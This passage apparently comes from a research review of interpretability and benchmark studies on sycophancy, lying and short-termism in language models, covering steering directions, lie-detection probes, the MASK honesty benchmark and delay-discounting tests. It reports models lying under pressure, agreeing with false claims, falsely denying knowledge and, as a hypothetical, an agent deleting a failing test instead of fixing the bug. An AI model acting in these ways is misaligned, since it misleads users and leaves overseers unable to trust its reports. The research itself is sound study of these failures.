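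The fall in the cosine may also have a simpler explanation. The activations might contain only two general signals, one for agreeing and one for the truth of the reply, since a model that agrees with a false claim gives a false reply. If we write each case as (agreement, truth), false agreement is (1, 0), correct agreement is (1, 1), and disagreement is (0, 1) when the model is right and (0, 0) when it is wrong. Subtracting the average of the other three cases from each kind of agreement gives (2/3, −2/3) for false agreement and (2/3, 2/3) for correct agreement. The cosine between these directions is 1 if the truth signal is absent, as it may be in the early layers, and 0 if the two signals are perpendicular and equally strong. These two signals could therefore produce the observed pattern without any separate representation of sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how false agreement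 relates to dishonesty.

Their tests on more natural material avoid the problem with the filter. One used questions about popular misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver airport. Without steering, Qwen3 30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers, which left room for false agreement to rise or fall, and agreed with a true claim in 6.2%. Steering had small but selective effects. Subtracting the false-agreement direction lowered false agreement by 4.5 points and correct agreement by only 0.2. Adding the correct-agreement direction raised correct agreement by 2.9 points and false agreement by 0.9.

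The other test used SYCON Bench, in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. Adding the false-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the correct-agreement direction. But both directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts (0.14 for false agreement and 0.10 for correct agreement). Neither direction affected praise.

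### Stated opinions and bare doubt

False agreement may have more than one mechanism. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for where a user's wrong opinion takes effect in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, they read off the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The model's preferences were similar with and without the opinion through the early layers, then diverged between about layers 16 and 19.

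Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced the opinion further back with a causal method called patching. They ran a model on a question alone, then on the same question with "I believe the answer is (B)" added, and copied one activation from the first run into the second. If this restored the correct answer, the activation it replaced had carried the opinion's influence. The opinion was affecting the place where the model forms its answer by about layer 12, but the model retrieved the answer itself only from layer 17 onwards.

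The opinion got there through a small set of attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another. Disabling a few of these heads in Llama removed most of the false agreement and hardly reduced accuracy on questions that didn't include an opinion. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the influence was spread over more heads.

Chen and colleagues then varied how the user expressed the opinion. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the question had no answer options, when the user proposed another answer after the model had replied, and when the user only described the answer ("the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen). When the user just asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of the ten were the same. The heads' effects in this case correlated at .27 with their effects in the original setup, compared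 with .73 to .86 for the other variations. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it.

Four shared heads is still well above chance. Two random sets of ten, drawn from the 544 heads in the Llama 3.1 8B layers that Chen and colleagues compared, would share 0.2 heads on average. The two mechanisms overlap, though much less than those for different ways of stating an opinion. This fits the behaviour of base models in Yao and colleagues' study, most of which shifted towards a suggested answer but usually kept their original answer when the user only expressed doubt. A benchmark that counts both kinds of changed answer together may be combining two partly separate weaknesses.

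### Facts and opinions

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether giving in on facts and on opinions share a direction. In their test conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position. The user then replies with one of ten blunt denials, such as "No, that's not right." The model's next response counts as sycophantic if it accepts the claim or adopts the opinion.

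The researchers calculated a direction from each kind of conversation and tested each direction on both kinds. They also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. Each probe score below is the chance that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so .50 is guessing. The steering figures are the largest change in the rate of sycophancy, in percentage points.

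| Comparison | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | .84 | −.11 |
| Probe trained on facts, tested on facts | .98 | .91 |
| Probe trained on facts, tested on opinions | .91 | .61 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on opinions | .93 | .92 |
| Probe trained on opinions, tested on facts | .87 | .70 |
| Factual sycophancy, steered with the factual direction | 68 | 22 |
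| Factual sycophancy, steered with the opinion direction | 64 | 11 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with the opinion direction | 80 | 59 |
| Opinion sycophancy, steered with the factual direction | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, the factual and opinion directions are nearly interchangeable. In Llama they are almost perpendicular, and each kind of sycophancy responds at least twice as strongly to its own direction as to the other. Baez and colleagues borrow their standard of evidence from the study of brain damage, where psychologists treat two abilities as distinct if each can be impaired while the other remains intact. The Llama results don't fully meet this standard, because the opinion direction still had half the effect of the factual direction on factual sycophancy. Nearly perpendicular directions can evidently feed into some of the same later computation.

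The two directions in Gemma could look alike partly because of how it words its replies. A classifier given only the text of those replies scored .97 on facts and .91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. If Gemma apologizes in the same phrases whenever it gives way, that would make the directions similar. Repeated phrasing is less likely to explain the steering results, which concern whether the model gives way at all.

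### Personality mixtures and three proposed modes

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) proposes that a sycophancy direction might be roughly a sum of personality directions, for example agreeableness minus conscientiousness. It compares a sycophancy direction with directions calculated for each of the six traits in HEXACO, a model of human personality that adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five. The comparison was made in four language models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

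The sycophancy direction was closest to extraversion, with some similarity to honesty-humility and little or none to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The results therefore did not support half of the example mixture. The researchers attribute the link with honesty-humility to modesty, yet one of the mixtures they propose requires low modesty. They describe the results as preliminary. They had not yet run causal tests, and they planned to vary the style of their examples to keep the trait directions from becoming entangled.

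The same three researchers, Jain, Yost and Abdullah, developed the idea in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026). They proposed three modes of sycophancy: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. They wrote a system prompt describing a person of each kind, plus a neutral one, and tested Gemma 2 9B with each prompt on 948 situations involving social pressure.

The modes were hard to distinguish by reading the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini was given the replies and asked which of five prompts had produced each one, the fifth being an instruction to resist sycophancy. It was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and recognized only 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant replies. But probes separated the modes perfectly at every layer the researchers examined, starting with layer 14. They conclude that sycophancy consists of distinct modes that are only partly visible in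 outputs.

This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the probes and GPT-4o-mini had different information. The probes used activations recorded at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The prompts described three different personalities, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the description.

As a check, Jain and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios without any persona, and new probes still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But these scenarios paired warmth with vulnerable people, approval with chances of advancement, and conflict avoidance with hostile opponents, so the probes could have been recognizing the situation rather than the mode. A harder test applied the probes trained on personas to the new scenarios. After a correction for the overall shift that a persona causes, they were right 58.3% of the time at layer 18 and 81.7%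 at layer 22, compared with 33.3% by chance. This suggests that the differences between the modes partly carry over to scenarios without personas.

The same data also contain evidence that the modes are unified. Measured as shifts from the neutral condition, the modes had cosines of .63 to .87 with one another, and their largest components were nearly parallel. Some of this similarity arises because all three shifts start from the same neutral condition. If the three modes and the neutral condition were all equally far apart, the shifts would have cosines of .50 even if the modes had nothing special in common. The observed values are higher, especially the .87 between warmth and conflict avoidance.

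Removing the 32 main directions for a mode had less than 7% of the effect of removing the layer's whole output, but adding just eight directions to a neutral run reproduced about 98% of the shift towards approval-seeking. Jain and colleagues infer that the model encodes each mode redundantly, so these directions can produce it but are not necessary for it. Another possible reason for the small effect of removal is that they removed the directions at only one layer and one position, so later layers could still use the persona in the prompt.

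### Why separability is weak evidence

In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate up to d + 1 points under any labeling, unless the points are specially arranged. The three modes supplied 2,844 activations with 3,584 numbers each, so a linear classifier could have fitted even random labels perfectly. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested linear classifiers on six text-classification datasets and 28 layers, and they separated the training examples without error in 152 of 168 cases.

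Testing a probe on new examples, as these sycophancy studies did, is a partial safeguard. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which linear probes scored well even on control tasks with random labels. Testing on new examples also doesn't remove other differences between the conditions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but the format of the tasks explained all of that accuracy, and causal experiments found no link between the geometry and how the model reasoned.

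The study of facts and opinions contains an even more direct example. Baez and colleagues trained probes to tell factual sycophancy from opinion sycophancy, and the probes scored 1.00 in both models. One of these was Gemma, which has the best causal evidence for a shared cause because either direction could control either behaviour. Perfect separability therefore should not be taken to rule out a shared cause.

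*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a similar mismatch in Llama 3 8B by testing both sides of each topic. When told to talk like a friend, the model agreed that cats are better than dogs and also that dogs are better than cats. It agreed that the Earth is round but not that it is flat. These sycophantic and factual agreements occupied clearly different regions of the activation space. Yet subtracting a general agreement direction reduced both, sycophantic agreement by 89% and factual agreement by 14%, from similar starting levels. The direction overlapped about equally with the two regions, so their geometry doesn't explain why sycophantic agreement fell so much more.

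Buchan's direction came from comparing all agreement with all disagreement, so it was bound to include agreement in general, and the result is compatible with the selective steering in Qwen. It shows that a difference can be easy to read from a model's activations and still not provide a way to change one behaviour alone. The sycophancy also depended heavily on the prompt. On the topics where the model had agreed with both sides 93% of the time, it did so only 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% when told to answer as an expert.

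### What a shared direction would show

Selective steering is better evidence of separate causes than a successful probe, because a probe may detect a difference that doesn't affect the behaviour. But steering can still miss a common cause further upstream, just as unscrewing one light bulb leaves another lit even if a single switch controls both. In Qwen3 30B, steering began to work around layer 20, after the two kinds of agreement had diverged, so it is little evidence about the signal they share in earlier layers.

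If a direction calculated from one behaviour also changes another, the two probably share part of a pathway. The examples used to calculate the direction must all come from one behaviour because, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out, a direction calculated from a mixture of flattery and false agreement will overlap with both even if they are unrelated. This is why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a whole. Researchers also need to check that the direction does not change correct agreement. If it does, it may have nothing to do with pleasing users. Gemma 3 12B passes the first test for facts and opinions, but nobody has reported the second for its directions.

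Even if the behaviours share a pathway, they may not be equally common, because one mechanism can respond more readily to some situations than to others. Before any steering, and leaving out unclear replies, Gemma gave way in 74% of the conversations about facts and 26% of those about opinions. A benchmark score on facts would therefore have badly overestimated how often this model gives way on opinions. Researchers also can't assume that a direction shared in one model is shared in another, since the same procedure found nearly perpendicular directions in Llama.

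## Dishonesty across kinds of lies

A model that correctly works out 17 × 6 and then accepts a user's answer of 112 is being sycophantic. If it still internally represents 102 as the right answer, it is also lying. Sycophancy and dishonesty overlap, and "dishonest" may cover as many separate behaviours as "sycophantic" does. Suppose a model writes advertisements for a heater, and its instructions mention that the heater failed a safety test.

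| What the model does | Kind | Does it state something it represents as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that the heater passed the test | Fabrication | Yes |
| Praises the heater and leaves out the test | Omission | No |
| Confidently gives next year's sales, which it cannot know | Overclaiming | Not necessarily |
| Writes that the heater runs on gas, having misread the instructions | Error | No |

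Only the fabrication is a lie in the strict sense. The model may fabricate or omit information because the operator told it to deceive customers, or it may do so unprompted because its goal is to sell heaters.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for lies separately from errors. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and that the model makes with the intent that someone believe it, and an error as a false belief. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the researchers infer it from the answers a model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive. They ask a neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and credit the model with a belief only if its answers are consistent. They then compare that belief with what the model says when a separate prompt gives it a reason to say something else, for example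 by asking for a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.

The benchmark has 1,500 such cases. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. Another language model extracts the claims from the replies, and the final labels agreed with hand labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. The test doesn't cover omission, and it assumes intent from the scenario instead of measuring it. As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its last reply had been a lie. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, so models can describe a statement they have just made much better than their general character on questionnaires.

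### Lies that look alike

If a probe trained on one kind of lie also detects another, the model represents something the two kinds have in common, which may be lying itself or only a feature of the prompts. As with sycophancy, a probe score of .50 is no better than chance. A score well below .50 means the probe rates honest replies as more likely to be lies than the actual lies, because the pattern it learned is reversed in the new examples.

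*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) provides the best evidence that lying is one thing. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, probes trained on lies about geography scored 1.00 on lies about science and history, and probes trained on English lies scored 1.00 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Nyoma also tested transfer between model families. Their activation spaces differ, so he described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 fixed, neutral prompts. Probes trained on one of three families then scored 0.933 on average on the others. When the method of eliciting the lie also changed, from a fiction game to a bluffing game, the average was 0.821.

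To check whether such signals reflect lying and not just wrong answers, Nyoma trained two small models. One learned the correct answers but gave wrong ones when a trigger word appeared, while the other learned only those same wrong answers and gave them every time. When the first model answered wrongly, its activations were less concentrated in a few main directions than the second's, by a factor of 2.1 to 2.3 on his measure. But the trigger word also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate lying.

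The perfect transfer scores have a similar weakness. All the lies in those tests came from one fiction-game template, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting the game format. Padding the honest prompts to the same length left the results across languages unchanged but reduced the Qwen-to-Phi-3 transfer score from .96 to nearly 0. Nyoma could not tell whether the difference in length had produced the original score or the padding had disturbed Phi-3. The models in the transfer tests had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they were instructed to tell every lie. These results are good evidence that instructed lies look alike whatever their topic or language, but lies told for different reasons might still differ.

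### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of falsehoods in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They began with five types of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical (the boiling point of water)
- logical (what follows from a set of premises)
- fictional (who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*)
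- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

They added two kinds of lie. In the sycophantic kind, the model drops its own answer to a science question and gives the one preferred by a user who claims expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" kind, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie.

Each probe scored above .95 on the type it was trained for, and probes for any of the five truth types worked well on the other four. Those probes scored only about .55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

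The expectation-inverted result is weak evidence about lying because it depends on an unusual definition. A user who asks for a dishonest character and gets a true statement has hardly been deceived. Probes trained on these examples scored about .28 on the five truth types, which would be .72 with the labels reversed, so they had apparently learned something about literal truth.

The sycophantic result matters more, but it too has another possible explanation. When a user with a doctorate in mathematics proposes an answer, a model may treat that as evidence and change its belief. Its new answer would then be an error rather than a lie, and a probe for known falsehoods should not detect it. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that might change a model's belief from MASK for this reason. Probes trained on the truth types other than ethics scored .74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions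 of Llama 70B and 8B, but .62 and .59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues infer that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods.

A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues therefore propose that a model has a spectrum of truth directions, from general ones that work for every kind to specific ones that work for only one. To find them, they trained a probe on all the kinds, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. The first direction they removed classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the kind. New probes trained separately on what remained of each kind were still accurate on that kind but close to chance on the rest. In another experiment, the researchers erased the information about one truth type and retrained the probes, which then transferred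 to some kinds but not others, so some directions are evidently shared by only a few kinds.

A direction that detects every kind of falsehood need not correspond to a single notion of truth. Suppose true statements sit at (0, 0), false statements about geography at (1, 0) and sycophantic lies at (0, 1). A probe that uses only one coordinate detects only one kind of falsehood. A probe that uses their sum detects both, even though the two kinds differ from true statements in separate coordinates. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be such combinations.

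Their steering results fit that suggestion. They steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio between the probability of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Specific directions raised this measure by .05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by .07. These effects are small, and the questions tested knowledge, not willingness to lie. The specific direction for sycophancy lowered the measure even more than the general one did.

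The study also found that the ordinary cosine between two probe directions is a poor guide to transfer, explaining 56% of the variation in scores. A weighted version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so dimensions along which the activations hardly vary have little effect. The formula gives the correlation between the scores that the two probes assign to the same test examples. If one probe is nearly perfect on those examples, the other must do well to the extent that its scores agree with the first probe's, so the close fit is not surprising. The fit does mean that a low ordinary cosine between the probes for two kinds of lie is weak evidence that the two kinds are unrelated.

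### On instruction and unprompted

In most studies of lying, researchers tell the model to lie because unprompted lies are harder to collect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous lies in Llama 3.1 70B. In the spontaneous condition, the model was given a fact and an incentive to hide it, but no instruction to deceive. While the model was replying, the cosine similarity between the directions for the two conditions was .52 for fabrication and .44 for omission, compared with about .01 by chance.

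Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored .999 on instructed deception, and the best probes trained on instructed deception scored .918 on spontaneous deception. Distinguishing the form of deception was harder. Probes trained to distinguish instructed fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, where guessing would give 33%. They classified nearly all honest replies as honest, so they evidently misclassified many spontaneous deceptions as honest too.

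Steering provides causal evidence for a shared component. Another language model rated how deceptive the replies were, from 0 to 100.

| Deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

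Steering with either direction reduced deception in both settings. Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham looked separately at the scenarios where it had occurred. In those scenarios, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. The directions that steered best came from the end of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular, with cosines of .05 or less. As with facts and opinions in Llama, directions with little geometric overlap could still influence the same behaviour. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another language model wrote.

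Lies can share a component and still differ greatly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, using the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive. They varied the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words from which they took activations. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and for 71.0% when they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

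The researchers then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten collections of lies. A probe with the usual general instructions averaged .689, and the best single probe averaged .721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each collection raised the average to .797. Some of that gain is luck, because the probe that scores best out of 23 on a collection will tend to look better than it is. The largest gain was on MASK's questions about well-known facts, where the general probe scored .374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored .697. On a game in which the model must convince a user of something false, the general probe scored .984. Probes trained on part of a collection and tested on the rest scored at least .993 on nine of the ten, which means that much of the difference between lies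 and honest replies is specific to each collection.

### False claims of ignorance

The least typical lies in these studies are denials of knowledge. A model correctly answers a hazardous question in one conversation, but says it doesn't know the answer when the setting suggests the user means harm. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrication, omission and exaggeration and tested them on four collections, including one of these denials. No single type of lie was the best training material for every collection, and mixing the types never gave the best result. Ordinary linear probes in Mistral Small 24B scored only about .14 on the denials, possibly because lies in the training material are usually confident false claims, whereas in the denial collection the confident replies are mostly the honest ones.

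In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked for two separate components of such a lie. They calculated persona directions by subtracting the model's average activation when it played honest characters from its average when it played deceptive ones. To calculate a knowledge direction, they put the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. Subtracting the activations for one set from those for the other cancels the effect of the denial's wording and leaves any signal of whether the denial is true.

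In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies about knowledge were denials, so a detector could score highly just by recognising the words "I do not know". The researchers therefore also compared lies and honest replies that used the same words. The table gives the scores of the best of their main persona directions and of the knowledge direction, along with the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

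| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .721 | .793 | .733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .550 | .602 | .584 |
| Mistral Small 24B | .784 | .840 | .755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .624 | .585 | .622 |

With the wording held constant, the persona directions separated lies from honest denials little or no better than random directions in three of the four models. The knowledge direction did clearly better in Llama and Mistral and slightly better in Qwen. Gemma produced only 34 such lies, too few to draw a conclusion. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so the knowledge direction's results may partly reflect the subject of the questions. Still, the results suggest that acting deceptively and knowing the answer are separate signals, and that some lies mainly show the signal for knowing the answer.

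The persona approach worked well on other kinds of lies in Llama. An expanded persona direction averaged .917 across collections that did not include the denials. But a direction calculated from sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters, none of them deceptive, averaged .936. The expanded persona direction therefore lacks what Campbell and Fiske call discriminant validity. These lies may share something broader than dishonesty, perhaps a readiness to go along with what the situation demands.

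The random directions give another reason to distrust high probe scores. On all the Llama replies about knowledge, without the control for wording, the comparable level for random directions was .926.

### Honesty and accuracy across models

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of .87) but also to lie more often (−.60 with the honesty score). The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive replies and cases without a consistent belief both raise it. Smaller models have consistent beliefs less often, which raises their scores, but the pattern is similar when those cases are left out. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper proposed dividing honest replies by the total of honest replies and lies. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first with 63%,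 followed by the older and far smaller Llama 2 7B Chat with 54%.

Newer models have weakened the link between size and lying. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* added seven models to the comparison. Accuracy still rose with computation, and most of the new models were at least as dishonest as the old trend predicted, but two of the most accurate were much more honest than predicted. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, honesty scores in October 2026 ranged from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, while Mistral Medium 3, released in the same month, scored 42.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1 with extended reasoning and 72.3 without it. The post *Smarter Models Lie Less* uses later scores from this benchmark to argue that honesty now improves with capability, but concedes that the correlation is not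 strong.

The sign of the correlation seems to depend on which models are in the sample, as one would expect if honesty under pressure depended mainly on how developers train their models. Honesty therefore passes the test of being distinct from capability better than many failure modes do. Ren and colleagues also found some agreement between methods when they had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. The more a model's choices favoured honest outcomes, the less it lied on MASK, with a correlation of −.52 when the lie rate included cases without a consistent belief.

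*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026), a study for the City of Amsterdam, tested more than 30 models in Dutch for a different kind of dishonesty, overclaiming. Its honesty test has 530 prompts that a model cannot properly answer, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. The score is the share of replies that acknowledge the problem.

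| Model | Factual accuracy | Acknowledging limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .76 | .14 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | .75 | .21 |
| Mistral Large 3 | .71 | .21 |

GPT-4o, an older model, scored .43 on acknowledging limits and was in the same top band for accuracy. Across the 30 models with published five-level ratings on both measures, the ratings correlate at .29 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .59). Samson and colleagues turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, which may have lowered GPT-5's scores in particular.

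A model that fails this test may believe what it writes, so a low score is not evidence that it would lie. Too few named models appear in both the Amsterdam results and the MASK leaderboard to calculate a useful correlation, so we don't know whether the models that overclaim most also lie most. MASK includes six kinds of situation, such as inventing statistics and repeating an earlier falsehood, and Ren and colleagues found lies in all of them. They report averages over all models for each kind, so we can't tell from these whether the models that invent the most statistics also repeat earlier falsehoods most often.

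## Short-termism in choices over time

People use "short-sighted" for at least three kinds of behaviour in a language model. A model may choose $100 today over $150 in a year. When an angry employee asks whether to resign tonight, it may encourage them to do so, which pleases them now but may harm them next month. When it works as an agent, carrying out a long task on its own, it may delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug that the test detects.

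Researchers have measured impatience about money many times. They have also studied faults similar to short-sighted advice, such as flattery and impulsiveness, but have hardly measured whether advice favours a user's present satisfaction over their later interests. There is even less evidence on whether agents take shortcuts because they prefer early results. No study seems to have tested whether any two of these three behaviours are correlated. All three might have the same cause, but an agent might also delete a test only because its training rewarded passing tests, regardless of how it would choose about money.

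### Delay discounting

A reward usually seems worth less the longer one has to wait for it, which economists and psychologists call delay discounting. The usual formula for people is hyperbolic:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay, V is the amount today that would be equally attractive, and k measures impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) takes its human benchmark from a 1999 study whose control group had a k of about .013 per day. For a person with that k, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/(1 + .013 × 30), or about $72 today. The person would take any amount above this indifference point today, but would wait if offered less. Researchers estimate k by finding the point at which someone's choice switches and solving the equation.

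Exponential discounting takes off the same fraction for every day of waiting:

V = A × δᴰ

With a δ of .989, $100 in 30 days is again worth about $72. But $100 in a year is worth about $17 under the hyperbolic formula and less than $2 under the exponential one.

The exponential and hyperbolic formulas also differ on whether a person's preference will reverse when both payments are delayed equally. Suppose a person can have $80 today or $100 in 30 days. Both formulas predict that the person will take the $80. If both payments are delayed by a year, the exponential formula still predicts the $80, because the extra wait shrinks both values by the same fraction. Under the hyperbolic formula, the $80 is then worth $13.90 and the $100 is worth $16.30, so the person prefers to wait for the $100. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses this reversal as its test for hyperbolic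 discounting in models.

### GPT-4o's discount curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the early case for a stable time preference in a language model. They had models choose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after delays of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model would choose half the time. If that sum were $1,250 at one year, for example, money a year away would keep 80% of its value. A hyperbolic curve closely fit the values estimated for GPT-4o, but an exponential curve did not. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models.

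Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the curve can't establish this, because a hyperbola can still be steep. With a discount rate (k) of 1 per month, money delayed by a year keeps only a thirteenth of its value. They also left out models whose answers produced no consistent curve, so the results don't show how common consistent preferences are. They found a regular pattern in GPT-4o's answers to one set of similar questions, which is much like high internal consistency on a questionnaire.

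Other question formats gave different results. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), which covered sums up to $1,000 and delays up to 50 years, every model discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the delay and the premium for waiting, and most models' willingness to wait did not change with them as expected. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that an early GPT model was somewhat more patient when questioned in languages whose grammar marks the future less strongly.

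### The same model, patient and impatient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues show how much the method matters by measuring the same models in two ways. They first gave them a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Then, for each choice, they adjusted the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model switched.

| | k from the questionnaire | Median k from the search | Switching points found |
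|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | .0025 | .018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | .0016 | .057 | 8 of 27 |
| Human controls | .013 | | |

The smaller Qwen model is about five times as patient as people when measured by the questionnaire, but slightly less patient than people when measured by the search. Claude and Gemini also had a k of .0016 on the questionnaire, but the search covered only the two Qwen models, so Claude's and Gemini's patience may depend just as much on the method.

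Asking for reasoning made the smaller model's choices harder to shift. It switched on only 10 of the 27 items, and in one case kept choosing $31 today over $620 in a week, giving "immediate access to the money" as the reason. The larger model became a little easier to shift, with 12 switching points instead of 8.

### Thirty models and one investment

In a larger experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. They gave each model 960 versions of the question, varying the order of the options, their labels (a and b, or x and y), the wording of the scenario and the time horizon, meaning the date by which the results had to count. Some versions stated no horizon, and these best measure a model's default preference.

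The table gives the percentage of long-term choices when the question stated no horizon.

| Model | Short-term option listed first | Long-term option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 92 | 100 |

Haiku mostly chose whichever option came second, so its overall rate of choosing the long-term option, 62%, is not good evidence of moderate patience. The last three models did prefer the later and larger sum, and the order of the options changed how often they chose it by at most nine percentage points.

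The size of the sum often mattered little. The Qwen models chose the long-term option at least 93% of the time at every amount, although GPT-5.4 chose it 62.5% of the time for $100,000 and always for $300,000 or more. The questionnaire would therefore have predicted Qwen's choices badly. With a k of .0025, $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900 today and $20,000 in six months about $13,700, so Qwen should have taken the earlier payment. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the mismatch is not necessarily incoherent, but a k estimated from small sums doesn't carry over to large ones.

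With a horizon of one, two or five years, the question has a correct answer, because only the six-month payment arrives in time. Large commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose it in 95–100% of cases. Most open models with about 4 billion parameters or fewer chose it less than half the time. Qwen3 4B Instruct chose the long-term option in 47%, 50% and 53% of cases at the three horizons. This near-even split came from the order of the options rather than indecision. The model generally took the option listed first, and its choice changed in at least 94% of pairs when the researchers swapped the two. Changing the labels had little effect on this model but changed the answers of several others at these horizons. Changing the wording of the scenario shifted some models' results by more than 20 points and others' hardly at all.

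The Claude models chose the short-term option at every horizon below ten years and switched almost completely to the long-term option at ten. Correct reasoning would produce the same switch, because the larger payment arrives at ten years. The switch therefore doesn't show that the models were following a simple cutoff rule rather than reasoning about the deadline, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues claim. Their better evidence is that the smaller Claude models, but not Opus, began to follow option order at horizons of 20 and 50 years, where the larger payment is still available.

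In these failures at one to five years, the model misunderstands deadlines, which is closer to a problem of capability than of patience. A model that accepts a payment that will arrive too late to be useful has made a mistake, however patient it is.

### Inside one model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also review earlier research by others, which found that language models represent time in orderly geometric patterns but plan poorly and lose track of real deadlines. They then searched Qwen3 4B Instruct for the components that affect a choice over time. Four methods pointed to layers 17–35. When they replaced activations with those from a prompt with a different time horizon, the attention component with the largest effect was in layer 24.

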